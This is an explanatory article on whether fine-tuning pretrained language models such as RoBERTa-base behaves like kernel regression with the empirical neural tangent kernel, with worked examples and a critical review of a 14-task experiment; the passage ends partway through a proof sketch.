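# Whether fine-tuning pretrained language models behaves like kernel regression

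## Fine-tuning, tangent features and kernel regression

To build a language model, developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text with a generic objective, such as predicting the next word or filling in missing words. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset for a particular task, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The network is a function f(x; θ) that takes an input text x and returns a score, where θ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, θ₀.

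The weights often move very little during fine-tuning. If they move little enough, the output changes almost in proportion to the weight change, and training amounts to kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts the answer for a new case from its similarity to the training cases. This idea is appealing partly because it might explain why a model with 100 million weights or more does not overfit when it trains on a couple of dozen examples, a question Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) asked in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. Nobody has a good general theory of how large neural networks generalize from so little data, but much of that theory exists for kernel regression.

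### Two ways to fine-tune a classifier

Suppose a model pretrained to fill in blanked-out words is fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative.

Standard fine-tuning adds a new layer to the pretrained network. The pretrained network turns the review into a hidden representation, the vector of activations it computes for an input at some layer, and the new layer maps that vector to one score per class. Training then updates the new layer and all the pretrained weights together. The new layer has no pretrained values to start from. In their experiments, Malladi and colleagues first trained it alone, with the rest of the network frozen, and then unfroze the other weights.

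Prompt-based fine-tuning needs no new layer. The practitioner appends a phrase such as "It was ___." to the review and uses the scores that the pretrained model gives to "great" and "terrible" in the blank as the class scores. Because the model learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, it can make sensible predictions before any fine-tuning. With such a prompt and no fine-tuning, RoBERTa-base, the 125-million-weight model that Malladi and colleagues used, correctly labelled 79% of the reviews in SST-2, a standard sentiment dataset.

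### Tangent features and the empirical kernel

The gradient of the pretrained model's output with respect to its weights, ∇f(x; θ₀), has one entry per weight. Each entry measures how sensitive the output for input x is to a small change in the corresponding weight. When used to describe x, this gradient is called the tangent feature vector of x, written φ(x). For RoBERTa-base, φ(x) has about 125 million entries, while a hidden representation has 768.

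The inner product of two such vectors measures how similar two inputs are from the standpoint of training:

k(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩

This is the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK), called "empirical" because it comes from an actual finite network. If k(x, x′) is large and positive, a small training step that raises the output on x′ also raises it on x. If it is zero, the step does not change the output on x to first order. When the model has several classes, each pair of inputs gets a small matrix with one entry for each pair of class scores.

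When a network ends in a linear layer, its tangent features include its last hidden representation, because the derivative of the output with respect to that layer's weights is exactly that representation. The tangent features also contain a great deal of information about how the output would respond to changes in the earlier layers' weights.

With tangent features in hand, one can write down the linearized model, which is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around its pretrained weights:

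f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨φ(x), θ − θ₀⟩

The model is linear in the weight change θ − θ₀ but usually not in the input, because the map from a text to its tangent features uses the whole pretrained network and is as complicated as the network itself. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes between linearity in the weights and linearity in the input.

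### Kernel regression

Kernel regression starts from N training inputs x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N and a fixed similarity function k. It predicts with a weighted sum of similarities:

h(x) = α₁ k(x, x₁) + … + α_N k(x, x_N)

Only the N coefficients α need fitting. Put all similarities between training inputs into an N × N matrix K. Asking the predictor to hit every training target means solving Kα = y, and the solution (when K is invertible) is α = K⁻¹y. Writing k(x, X) for the row of similarities between x and the training inputs, the prediction is

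h(x) = k(x, X) K⁻¹ y

An exact fit is a bad idea when some labels are wrong, so practitioners often add a positive number ρ, called a ridge term, to each diagonal entry of the matrix K and predict with k(x, X)(K + ρI)⁻¹y. This pulls predictions toward zero. With a single training example whose similarity to itself is 2, a ridge term of 2 halves the prediction.

With this method, a model trained on 32 reviews has 32 coefficients to fit, however many weights it has. Those are enough to fit 32 arbitrary labels, so the small number of coefficients doesn't by itself resolve the overfitting puzzle. The model predicts well on new reviews only if the kernel assigns high similarity to reviews with the same label.

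### Why training the linearized model is kernel regression

The equivalence follows from a few lines of algebra. Let w be the weight change θ − θ₀ and f₀ the pretrained model's output. The squared loss on the training set is half the sum of (f_lin(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

Each example contributes a product of two factors to the gradient of this loss. The first is the output derivative, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output. For squared loss, it equals the current error rᵢ = f_lin(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The second is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights, which for the linearized model stays fixed at φ(xᵢ) during training. A gradient step with learning rate η therefore subtracts η rᵢ φ(xᵢ) from w for each training example.

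Since w starts at zero and every step adds multiples of the training examples' tangent features, w is always of the form c₁φ(x₁) + … + c_Nφ(x_N). Substitute that into the linearized model:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + c₁ k(x, x₁) + … + c_N k(x, x_N)

This is already a kernel predictor with an extra term f₀(x). What remains is to find where the coefficients end up. One step changes c to c − ηr, which changes the vector of errors from r to (I − ηK)r. Along each eigenvector of K, with eigenvalue λ, the error shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ per step. If all eigenvalues are positive and η is below 2 divided by the largest of them, the errors go to zero. Zero error means Kc = y − f₀(X), where f₀(X) lists the pretrained outputs on the training inputs, and so training ends at

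f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

Lee and colleagues also give the solution at every intermediate moment, so one can compute the linearized model's output at any point in training without running it. Directions with large eigenvalues converge first. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018), which introduced and named this kernel, gives that as a reason to stop training early, because the slow directions tend to be the noisy ones.

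When weights far outnumber examples, many weight changes fit the training data equally well. Gradient descent from θ₀ converges to the one with the smallest norm, because its updates stay in the span of the training examples' tangent features. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) describes this bias toward the minimum-norm solution as characteristic of kernel training.

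In fine-tuning, a ridge term corresponds to a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights. In *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, Hu, Li and Yu (2019) added a penalty of (ρ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training loss, in notation adapted here, and proved that gradient descent on the linearized model then converges to kernel regression with ridge term ρ. The update for the coefficients becomes c ← c − η(r + ρc), which stops changing c when (K + ρI)c = y − f₀(X). Hu and colleagues used the penalty to stop networks from memorizing wrong labels.

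Their formula omits f₀ because they assume that the network's output starts near zero. They describe ways to arrange this, such as multiplying the output by a small factor or training the difference between two identical copies of the network. This does no harm to a randomly initialized network, whose first outputs are noise, but it would discard the 79% accuracy that the prompted language model has before fine-tuning. The kernel should instead fit the pretrained model's residuals, y − f₀(X), and the prediction should add f₀(x) back.

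Papers on language models differ on how to treat the pretrained model's output, f₀. Malladi and colleagues add it to the kernel's output, though they also tried leaving it out in their search over settings. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, include f₀ in their linearized model but then set up a kernel regression on the targets themselves, assuming that the solution lies in or close to the set of functions the kernel can express. Without a ridge term, the two formulas agree only if f₀ is zero or is itself a kernel predictor built on the training inputs.

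Classifiers usually train on a logistic or cross-entropy loss. The argument about w still holds, with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output now equal to the predicted probability minus the label. The closed-form solution no longer applies, so Malladi and colleagues fitted the coefficients of their standard kernels by gradient descent on a regularized logistic loss.

### Two conditions for kernel behavior

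All of this holds exactly for the linearized model but only approximately for a real network. Malladi and colleagues define kernel behavior by two conditions.

Linearization requires the change in the network's output to be close to the first-order term, the inner product of the tangent features with the weight change. The fixed-features property requires the tangent features to stay close to their values before training, so that ∇f(x; θₜ) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀) at every step t.

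Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) here updates on one training example xₜ at a time. Let χₜ be the output derivative on that example. If linearization holds, step t changes the output on another input x by −ηχₜ⟨∇f(x; θₜ₋₁), ∇f(xₜ; θₜ₋₁)⟩. The inner product is a kernel evaluated at the current weights, so it can change at every step. If the fixed features condition also holds, the pretrained gradients can replace the current ones, and the change becomes −ηχₜ k(x, xₜ), with the same kernel for the whole run.

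With a small enough learning rate, linearizing each training step is accurate for almost any smooth network, so whether fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression depends mostly on whether the features stay fixed. Linearization is a stronger assumption when a single Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights must stay accurate all the way to the fine-tuned weights. Malladi and colleagues tested this stronger version empirically.

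### A worked example: f(x) = a·b·x

Both conditions can hold or fail even in a network with two weights and no nonlinearity. An example is f(x) = a·b·x, with a = b = 1 as the "pretrained" weights, trained on the single input x = 1 with squared loss.

The derivative of the output with respect to a is b·x, and the derivative with respect to b is a·x. The kernel is therefore k(x, x′) = (a² + b²)·x·x′, and the coefficient a² + b² starts at 2. Because a and b start equal and have equal gradients whenever a = b, they stay equal throughout training.

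If the target is 1.1, training must raise the product ab from 1 to 1.1, so both weights end at √1.1, about 1.049. The coefficient a² + b² rises from 2 to 2.2. The linear Taylor expansion, evaluated at the trained weights, gives 1 + 0.049 + 0.049, or about 1.098, which nearly matches the true output of 1.1.

If the target is 4, both weights end at 2, the coefficient rises from 2 to 8, and the tangent features at x = 1 change from (1, 1) to (2, 2). The first-order Taylor expansion, evaluated at the trained weights, gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so it accounts for two thirds of the output's rise from 1 to 4. It leaves out the product of the two weight changes, which is 1.

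| | Target 1.1 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights (a = b) | 1.049 | 2 |
| Kernel coefficient, before and after | 2 and 2.2 | 2 and 8 |
| Taylor expansion at the trained weights | 1.098 | 3 |
| Share of the true change it captures | 98% | 67% |
| Weights after training the linearized model instead | 1.05 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the linearized model itself is trained on the target 4. It reaches 4 by moving each weight to 2.5, but the real network outputs 6.25 with those weights. Evaluating the Taylor expansion at the fine-tuned weights and training the linearized model from scratch are therefore separate tests, and they can give different answers about the same task.

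Training also speeds up as the kernel grows. Near the end of the run with target 4, each gradient step removes a share of the remaining error about four times as large as the starting kernel would predict. A learning rate of 0.5 is stable for the linearized model but would make the real network unstable around its solution.

With only one input dimension, kernel regression and the trained network end at the same function, 4x. They can differ when we add a second input dimension with its own weight. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = b·(a·x₁ + c·x₂), all three weights start at 1, and we train only on (1, 0). The kernel between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 1, and the kernel of (1, 0) with itself is 2. For target 4, kernel regression predicts 1 + (1/2)·3 = 2.5 on (0, 1), while the trained network, with a = b = 2 and c = 1, returns 2. For target 1.1, the two predictions are 1.05 and 1.049. The formula needs f₀, because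 without it the kernel prediction for target 1.1 would be 0.55.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, give a general criterion for telling such cases apart in advance. They call training lazy when the model stays close to its linearization until training stops. (Every smooth model does so at the very beginning.) For squared loss, training is lazy if the following ratio is much smaller than 1:

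(distance from the starting output to the target) × (size of the second derivative) ÷ (size of the first derivative)²

In the two-weight example the second derivative has size 1 and the squared length of the gradient is 2, so the ratio is half the distance to the target. It is 0.05 for target 1.1 and 1.5 for target 4. A model stays near its linearization if its output starts close enough to the target, given how quickly its gradient changes. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a large ratio suggests that the linearization may fail but doesn't prove it.

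### Feature learning, the opposite case

Training that substantially changes the tangent features is called feature learning, or in some papers the rich or active regime, as opposed to the lazy or kernel regime. Woodworth and colleagues showed that in a class of multilayer models, large starting weights lead to kernel training and small ones to rich training.

Papers differ on what counts as lazy learning. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) calls learning lazy when the neural tangent kernel stays constant, while *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) calls it lazy when the hidden representations barely change. For a linear network with one hidden layer, the kernel is the sum of two parts, one built from the hidden representations and the other from the output weights. In the two-weight example, with a·x as the hidden representation, these parts are a² and b². The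 output weights, and therefore the kernel, can change while the hidden representations stay the same, so a change in the kernel does not by itself show that the model represents its inputs differently.

Lazy training hurts performance when the starting features are poor. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, lazy networks trained to judge whether two inputs were the same relied on statistical associations, needed a lot of training data and were very sensitive to the input dimension. Networks in the rich regime reached the best attainable accuracy once they had trained on enough different symbols. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks performed worse when forced into lazy training, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the successes of deep learning.

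For language models, this argument applies mainly to pretraining. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) argues that *feature learning* in the strict sense happens during pretraining, because networks in the infinitely wide kernel limit cannot learn features, and pretrained language models such as BERT depend on learned features. The kernel in fine-tuning comes from weights that feature learning has already shaped, so fine-tuning can be lazy and still start from good features.

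### Infinitely wide networks and pretrained ones

The best-known guarantee of a constant kernel comes from Jacot and colleagues. They studied fully connected networks whose weights start as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution. They proved that as the number of units in each hidden layer goes to infinity, the kernel at the start of training converges to a non-random limit and stays constant during training.

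Each entry of the kernel is in effect an average over the units of a layer. If the weights are random and independent, the law of large numbers makes this average converge to a fixed value as the number of units grows. During training, each unit's activation changes less in a wider layer, so the kernel barely changes. The many small changes in activation still add up, which is how the lower layers contribute to learning. Jacot and colleagues compared networks with 500 and 10,000 units per layer after 200 training steps. The narrower network's kernel had visibly grown, while the wider network's had hardly changed.

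This theorem does not cover pretrained weights. Its averaging argument requires independently drawn weights, and training on text makes the weights depend on one another. The limiting kernel of Jacot and colleagues also differs from the kernel that matters in fine-tuning. It is determined only by the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of its random weights, so it reflects no training data, whereas the eNTK at pretrained weights depends on what the network learned in pretraining. Malladi and colleagues point out that practitioners usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update and therefore requires a different kernel.

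The kernel is still defined here, since any differentiable network has tangent features at any weights, but those features are not guaranteed to stay fixed during fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues were encouraged by earlier work on image recognition, in which kernel regression at the pretrained weights came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of fine-tuning on several tasks. Such a match shows that the pretrained tangent features carry enough information to do the task. Whether fine-tuning itself behaves like kernel regression has to be measured separately, because two methods can reach similar accuracy in different ways.

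## Tests on fourteen language tasks

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, ran the image-recognition experiments that encouraged Malladi and colleagues. The experiments used residual networks, a common type of image classifier, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each of four new datasets, Wei and colleagues gave the network a new random output layer and compared SGD fine-tuning of the whole network, kernel regression with the eNTK, and linear regression on the network's last hidden representation. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified.

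| Network and dataset | Last-layer regression | eNTK regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 on Flowers-102 | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-101 on Food-101 | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

Kernel regression was less accurate than fine-tuning on all four datasets, by 1.4 to 6.0 points. The gap is modest, though on CIFAR-10 kernel regression made about 56% more mistakes. But it was much more accurate than regression on the last layer. It achieved 66% to 83% of fine-tuning's improvement over that baseline, so most of the benefit of adjusting the earlier layers was already available from the pretrained tangent features.

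Wei and colleagues made this comparison to check that their kernels were good enough to be worth studying. They mainly wanted to know which theories correctly predict the error of kernel regression, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether fine-tuning was close to linear. Malladi and colleagues needed to know how close to linear it was, so they measured this directly.

### The experiment

Malladi and colleagues tested one model, RoBERTa-base, on 14 classification tasks. In eight of them, the model reads a single text and judges the sentiment of a review (SST-2, SST-5, MR and CR), the polarity of an opinion (MPQA), whether a sentence is subjective (Subj), the type of a question (TREC) or the topic of a news story (AG News). In the other six, it reads a pair of texts and judges whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI, SNLI and RTE), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI)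 or whether two texts mean the same thing (MRPC and QQP).

The tests used 16 or 64 training examples per class, drawn at random five times for each task. Another comparison of scores used 512 examples per class, with three draws. All the results below use a prompt; without one, the kernel fell much further behind fine-tuning on several tasks.

Each draw came with a validation set of the same size, used to choose settings. The choices were 15 combinations of batch size and learning rate for SGD fine-tuning, and 25 combinations of ridge strength and scaling of the pretrained model's output for the kernel. In a two-class task with 16 examples per class, the validation set has 32 examples, so one example changes accuracy by about 3 percentage points and the choice of settings is noisy for both methods.

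The kernels are large even at this scale. With N training examples and C classes, Malladi and colleagues' kernel matrix has C·N rows. For MNLI, which has three classes, 512 examples per class give 4,608 rows. The matrix is this large because they kept every interaction between classes. Wei and colleagues could treat the classes as C separate regressions that share one kernel because their output layers were random, but a prompted language model has pretrained scores for its label words.

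They then ran three tests.

- **Accuracy.** The kernel "solves" a task if its score is at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score.
- **Linearization.** They put the fine-tuned weights into the Taylor expansion around the pretrained weights and measured how well the expansion classified test examples. The task passes if the expansion recovers at least 50% of fine-tuning's improvement over the pretrained model.
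- **Fixed features.** They computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning and averaged the relative change over its entries. The task passes if the average is below 2.0.

The definition of kernel behavior contains no numerical cut-offs. Malladi and colleagues chose cut-offs by hand for ease of presentation and urged readers to look at the underlying numbers.

### Results with 16 and 64 examples per class

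Malladi and colleagues' main result is that the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks and that 8 of those 12 also showed kernel behavior. They report that TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA consistently did not, and suggest that the prompts for these tasks fit the inputs badly. AG News also lacked kernel behavior when they fine-tuned with Adam. By elimination, the eight are the four review tasks, Subj, RTE, MRPC and QQP, though RTE is doubtful because they also write that linearization is not very strong there.

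The table shows the seven tasks that allow a full comparison at 64 examples per class. Scores are accuracies in percent, averaged over the five draws. The table compares kernel regression with SGD fine-tuning, but the Taylor expansion uses weights from Adam fine-tuning, so each method has its own reference column.

| Task | No fine-tuning | SGD fine-tuning | Kernel regression | Adam fine-tuning | Taylor expansion at Adam weights | Share of Adam's gain recovered |
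|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.0 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 93% |
| MR | 71.9 | 85.6 | 86.4 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 93% |
| CR | 86.2 | 94.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.0 | 104% |
| SST-5 | 32.6 | 45.8 | 46.0 | 48.5 | 42.9 | 65% |
| QNLI | 51.2 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 74.2 | 60.4 | 40% |
| MNLI | 48.1 | 68.7 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 55.1 | 35% |
| SNLI | 49.8 | 77.3 | 65.5 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 26% |

The share in the last column is the expansion's gain over the pretrained model divided by Adam's gain. For SST-2 that is (88.6 − 79.0) / (89.3 − 79.0), or 9.6 / 10.3.

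The results on the two-class review tasks strongly support the kernel view. The kernel is within one percentage point of fine-tuning in accuracy, and the Taylor expansion recovers nearly all of the improvement from fine-tuning. On SST-2, the half-point gap between the kernel and fine-tuning is about four of the 872 test reviews.

On MNLI, SNLI and QNLI, most of the improvement came from terms that the linear expansion leaves out. The expansion did even worse with 16 examples per class. On MNLI it scored 43.6%, compared with 48.1% for the pretrained model before fine-tuning and 56.8% after. On SNLI the corresponding scores were 47.2%, 49.8% and 64.6%. The expansion's scores varied a lot between draws (a standard deviation of 6.4 points on MNLI), so I wouldn't conclude that it is reliably worse than no fine-tuning, but it showed no sign of a gain on either task.

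The count of 12 solved tasks depends on the criterion. The 90% rule, applied to the average SGD scores, gives 11 tasks at both 16 and 64 examples per class, with TREC, MNLI and SNLI falling short. If the kernel only has to come within ten percentage points of fine-tuning at both sizes, 12 tasks qualify. Malladi and colleagues also mention 10 tasks in their discussion of the same results.

### How lenient the thresholds are

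The 90% rule does not account for the model's score before fine-tuning. On CR, the threshold is 84.9 (90% of the fine-tuned score of 94.3), but the pretrained model already scores 86.2, so a kernel that learned nothing from the training data would pass. On SST-2, the threshold is 80.7 and the pretrained model scores 79.0, so a kernel could pass with about a sixth of the gain from fine-tuning. Passing therefore gives little information on these two tasks, although the kernels tested scored far above both thresholds.

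The rule also hides differences between very accurate models. With 512 examples per class, the kernel reaches 88.2% accuracy on TREC and fine-tuning reaches 97.2%. The kernel passes the 90% rule even though it makes more than four times as many mistakes as fine-tuning.

The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x illustrates the other two thresholds. For a target T at x = 1, both weights end at √T, and the Taylor expansion recovers a share 2/(√T + 1) of the change in output. This share is at least 50% for every target up to 9, and at target 9 the kernel has grown ninefold.

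That run would fail the threshold on kernel change, but this threshold is also loose. If relative change means the size of the change divided by the starting value, an average of 2.0 allows the typical entry to triple or reverse its sign. In the two-weight network, every target from 1 up to just short of 3 passes both tests, although the kernel almost triples at the upper end of that range and few people would call it fixed.

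Most of the measured changes were well below 2.0. At 64 examples per class, the average relative change of the SGD kernel was 0.37 on MR, 0.66 on SST-2 and CR, and 1.04 on Subj. Still, 0.66 is a large change for one of the cleanest cases. Entries that start near zero can inflate the average, so it may overstate how much the kernel changed.

Malladi and colleagues write that the distance is below 2 for tasks the kernel can solve. Their data include an exception, AG News at 16 examples per class, where the kernel scores 82.1% against 84.2% for fine-tuning but the average distance is 3.52. The standard deviation across draws is 4.44, so one or two unusual runs probably account for most of that average.

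MPQA's kernel changed by only 0.44 at 64 examples per class, less than SST-2's, and kernel regression reached 96% of the fine-tuned score. MPQA is still listed among the tasks without kernel behavior, which suggests that the linearization condition failed.

These two findings are compatible because the kernel contains only the inner products of tangent features. If fine-tuning rotated every tangent feature vector in the same way, all the inner products would stay the same. A Taylor expansion built from the old vectors could then fail, but training with small steps would still follow kernel regression, since the effect of each step depends only on the current inner products. Nobody has shown that this happens on MPQA. Still, the possibility makes an unchanged kernel weaker evidence for fixed features than it seems, and a failed Taylor expansion weaker evidence against kernel regression.

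### Similar accuracy, different training

None of the three tests compares the predictions of the kernel and the fine-tuned model example by example. Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can make different mistakes. With accuracies of 89.7% and 89.2% on a two-class task, they could disagree on as few as 0.5% of the examples or as many as 21.1%.

The linearization test adds most on the inference tasks, where kernel regression recovers much more of the gain than the Taylor expansion does:

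| Task, 64 examples per class | Share of SGD's gain recovered by kernel regression | Share of Adam's gain recovered by the Taylor expansion |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 75% | 40% |
| MNLI | 60% | 35% |
| SNLI | 57% | 26% |

The two columns involve different optimizers, so the comparison is rough. But SGD and Adam fine-tuning score within 4 points of each other on these tasks, and the differences between the columns are large. Those differences probably arose because the tasks had a good linear solution, which kernel regression found, while fine-tuning reached a different solution.

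Malladi and colleagues give a similar explanation for AG News, where the kernel did well but Adam fine-tuning did not behave like a kernel method. They suggest that a very small learning rate would also have solved the task and kept training close to linear. Their search picked the learning rate with the best validation score, which was larger and took training along a more complicated path. If so, whether fine-tuning shows kernel behavior depends partly on the learning rate.

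The paper's statements about linearization are hard to reconcile. It states that linearization and fixed features both hold for all tasks the kernel can solve. That would mean all 12 solved tasks showed kernel behavior, but only 8 did. It also states that the kernel could sometimes solve QNLI and RTE, although linearization was not very strong on those tasks.

QNLI is an example of this conflict. At 64 examples per class, the SGD kernel reaches 92% of the fine-tuned score and passes the accuracy test, while the Taylor expansion recovers only 40% of Adam's gain. The kernels meant for Adam reach 88% and 90% of Adam's score, just under the passing threshold, so part of the conflict comes from mixing optimizers. The count of 8 is the safer summary of the experiment.

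In a few cases the kernel beat fine-tuning. On MR with 16 examples per class, it scored 84.7% against 83.2%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that kernel regression handles unusual training examples better because it can give them small coefficients, whereas fine-tuning follows their noisy gradients. The gap is smaller than the variation between draws, so chance may also explain it.

### What happens with more training data

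If fine-tuning behaved like kernel regression, their scores would stay close as the dataset grows. The table lists SGD fine-tuning first and kernel regression second. The MRPC scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| MRPC | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
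| QNLI | 62.1 / 60.1 | 72.8 / 67.3 | 81.9 / 76.1 |
| MNLI | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| SNLI | 65.7 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 65.5 | 83.9 / 74.6 |
| TREC | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

On MNLI, the gap grows from 6.2 points to 8.3 and then 11.0. On MRPC, which counted as showing kernel behavior, it grows from 0.5 to 8.5. On SST-2, it stays within a point throughout.

The gap is larger at 512 examples per class than at 16 on nine of the 14 tasks and smaller on the other five. Excluding TREC, which has by far the largest gap at 16 examples, the average gap rises from 2.3 points to 3.1 and then 4.1 as the number of examples grows.

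On TREC, the accuracy gap instead narrows with more examples, from 24.3 points to 9.0, partly because fine-tuning already reaches 93% with 64 examples per class and has little room to improve. By the ratio of errors, though, the kernel falls further behind on TREC as well. It makes 2.2 times as many errors as fine-tuning at 16 examples per class, 3.3 times as many at 64 and 4.2 times as many at 512.

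On the hard tasks, extra data does not make up for the fixed kernel. Kernel regression with 512 examples per class still scores below fine-tuning with 64 on MNLI, SNLI, MRPC and TREC.

One natural explanation is that a larger dataset gives fine-tuning more information to improve its features, while the kernel is limited to the features from pretraining. Consistent with this, the SGD kernel changed more with 64 examples per class than with 16 on six of the eight single-sentence tasks.

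The experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. Malladi and colleagues trained for up to 32 steps per training example, so on MNLI the limit rises from 1,536 steps at 16 examples per class to 49,152 at 512. More steps give the weights more opportunity to move away from their starting point, regardless of the data. Training longer on the small datasets, or for fewer steps on the large ones, would help separate the two effects. Testing the Taylor expansion at 512 examples per class would also help, since the linearization results cover only 16 and 64.

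For kernel regression itself, the effect of more data is fairly predictable. Wei and colleagues found that an old formula, generalized cross-validation, accurately forecasts the test error of eNTK regression on images across many dataset sizes and ridge terms. With ridge term ρ and with λ₁, …, λ_N for the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix K, the forecast is

test error ≈ training error ÷ (average of ρ/(ρ + λᵢ))²

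Both errors are mean squared errors. When the eigenvalues are large compared with ρ, the fit follows the training labels closely, the average is small, and the formula multiplies the training error by a large factor. If every eigenvalue equals ρ, the average is one half and the forecast is four times the training error.

Simpler measures of complexity tracked test error poorly in the same experiments. Many bounds on test error grow with the norm of the fitted weights divided by √N. On a clothing-image dataset, Wei and colleagues found that this quantity rose with more data while test error fell.

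They also compared pretrained kernels with kernels from randomly initialized networks. The pretrained ones generalized better because the correct labels lined up better with the kernel's large-eigenvalue directions. This bears on the overfitting puzzle because it shows that pretraining makes the distinctions that matter for the task easy for the kernel to fit. Malladi and colleagues hope to use the kernel's eigenvalues to study overfitting in language models. The results on SST-2 make that reasonable for sentiment classification, but on MNLI with 512 examples per class, a theory of the kernel would describe a model 11 points worse than the one people train.

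### Later tests and citations

It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the full 14-task experiment or run it on a second model. Malladi and colleagues list the single model, the few-shot setting and the specific prompts as limitations, and they note that computing the kernel takes a lot of processing.

The closest thing to a later test is a study by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues. They also used RoBERTa-base, but with far more than a few dozen training examples, and they fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. On two tasks, they measured how far the fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of its linearized counterpart, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are the same. In ordinary fine-tuning, with no penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, the divergence was 0.21 on CoLA, a task about whether sentences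 are grammatical, and 0.54 on SST-2.

A divergence of 0.54 is substantial. If it is a per-example average in natural-log units, it is about what one gets when one model is certain of an answer and the other gives that answer a probability of 58%. Training on SST-2 therefore departed clearly from linearity in this set-up, although it was nearly linear in the few-shot experiment. The two experiments differ too much in dataset size and method for this to count as a failed replication, but it suggests that the few-shot result may not hold for training on a full dataset. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also read the earlier results as evidence that linearization does not always occur in fine-tuning.

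Other papers have treated the result with varying caution. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) replaces fine-tuning with eNTK regression to save computation when estimating how much each training example contributed to a prediction, and cites Malladi and colleagues as evidence that the two methods perform similarly. *MLP Fusion* (2023) says the kernel captures the training dynamics of language models only "in some cases".

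*Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) makes the broader claim that late-stage fine-tuning of many, though not all, modern architectures takes place in the kernel regime. The 14-task experiment does not support this claim, because it covers only one model, with 125 million weights, and the kernel formula that Malladi and colleagues derived for Adam applies to the early stage of training.

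## How a prompt can keep fine-tuning close to linear

An SGD step is proportional to the output derivative, which is close to zero when the model already gives the right answer a high probability. The step is then tiny and the features barely change. Malladi and colleagues propose that this is why prompts matter. The model learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, and a good prompt turns classifying a film review into filling in a blank. Fine-tuning then continues a task the model can already largely do, whereas a new output layer has to be trained from scratch.

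The mechanism works because the linear and nonlinear parts of a step shrink at different rates. In the two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x, with both weights at 1 and the input at 1, a step with learning rate η and output derivative χ changes each weight by −ηχ. The output changes by

−2ηχ + η²χ²

The first term is the linear prediction and the second is its error. Halving χ halves the first term and quarters the second. With η = 0.5 and a target of 4, χ is −3 and the error is 75% of the linear prediction. With a target of 1.1, χ is −0.1 and the error is 2.5%.

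### The natural-task condition

Malladi and colleagues state the idea as a limit. Take one architecture, one pretraining dataset and one optimizer, and pretrain the network at larger and larger widths n. In a transformer, n is the length of the hidden representation. A task is natural if, before any fine-tuning, the output derivative goes to zero on every example (x, y) as the width grows:

χ(x, y, fₙ) → 0 as n → ∞

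Here fₙ is the pretrained network of width n. The prompt counts as part of the input, so a task can be natural with one prompt and not with another. A randomly initialized output layer cannot meet the condition, because its predictions before fine-tuning are random at any width.

This condition is demanding because, with cross-entropy loss, the output derivative vanishes on every example only if the model's probability for the labelled answer approaches 1 on every example. A dataset with wrong or arbitrary labels will not satisfy it, since there is no reason to expect that pretraining a wider network on more text would push the probability of such labels toward 1.

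Malladi and colleagues then prove that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task has both linearization and fixed features in the limit of infinite width. The network must also be stable, meaning that its output does not grow with width, and non-trivial, meaning that training can change its output. Finally, the network must be expressible as a Tensor Program, a sequence of matrix multiplications, elementwise nonlinearities and averages. Transformers can be written this way, which makes it possible to work out how the size of every quantity in training scales with width.

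### The proof in plain steps

Malladi and colleagues illustrate their general proof with a linear network with three layers, f(x) = VᵀWUx, in which V stays frozen. If one step changes W by ΔW and U by ΔU, the output changes by

VᵀΔW·Ux + VᵀW·ΔUx + VᵀΔW·ΔUx

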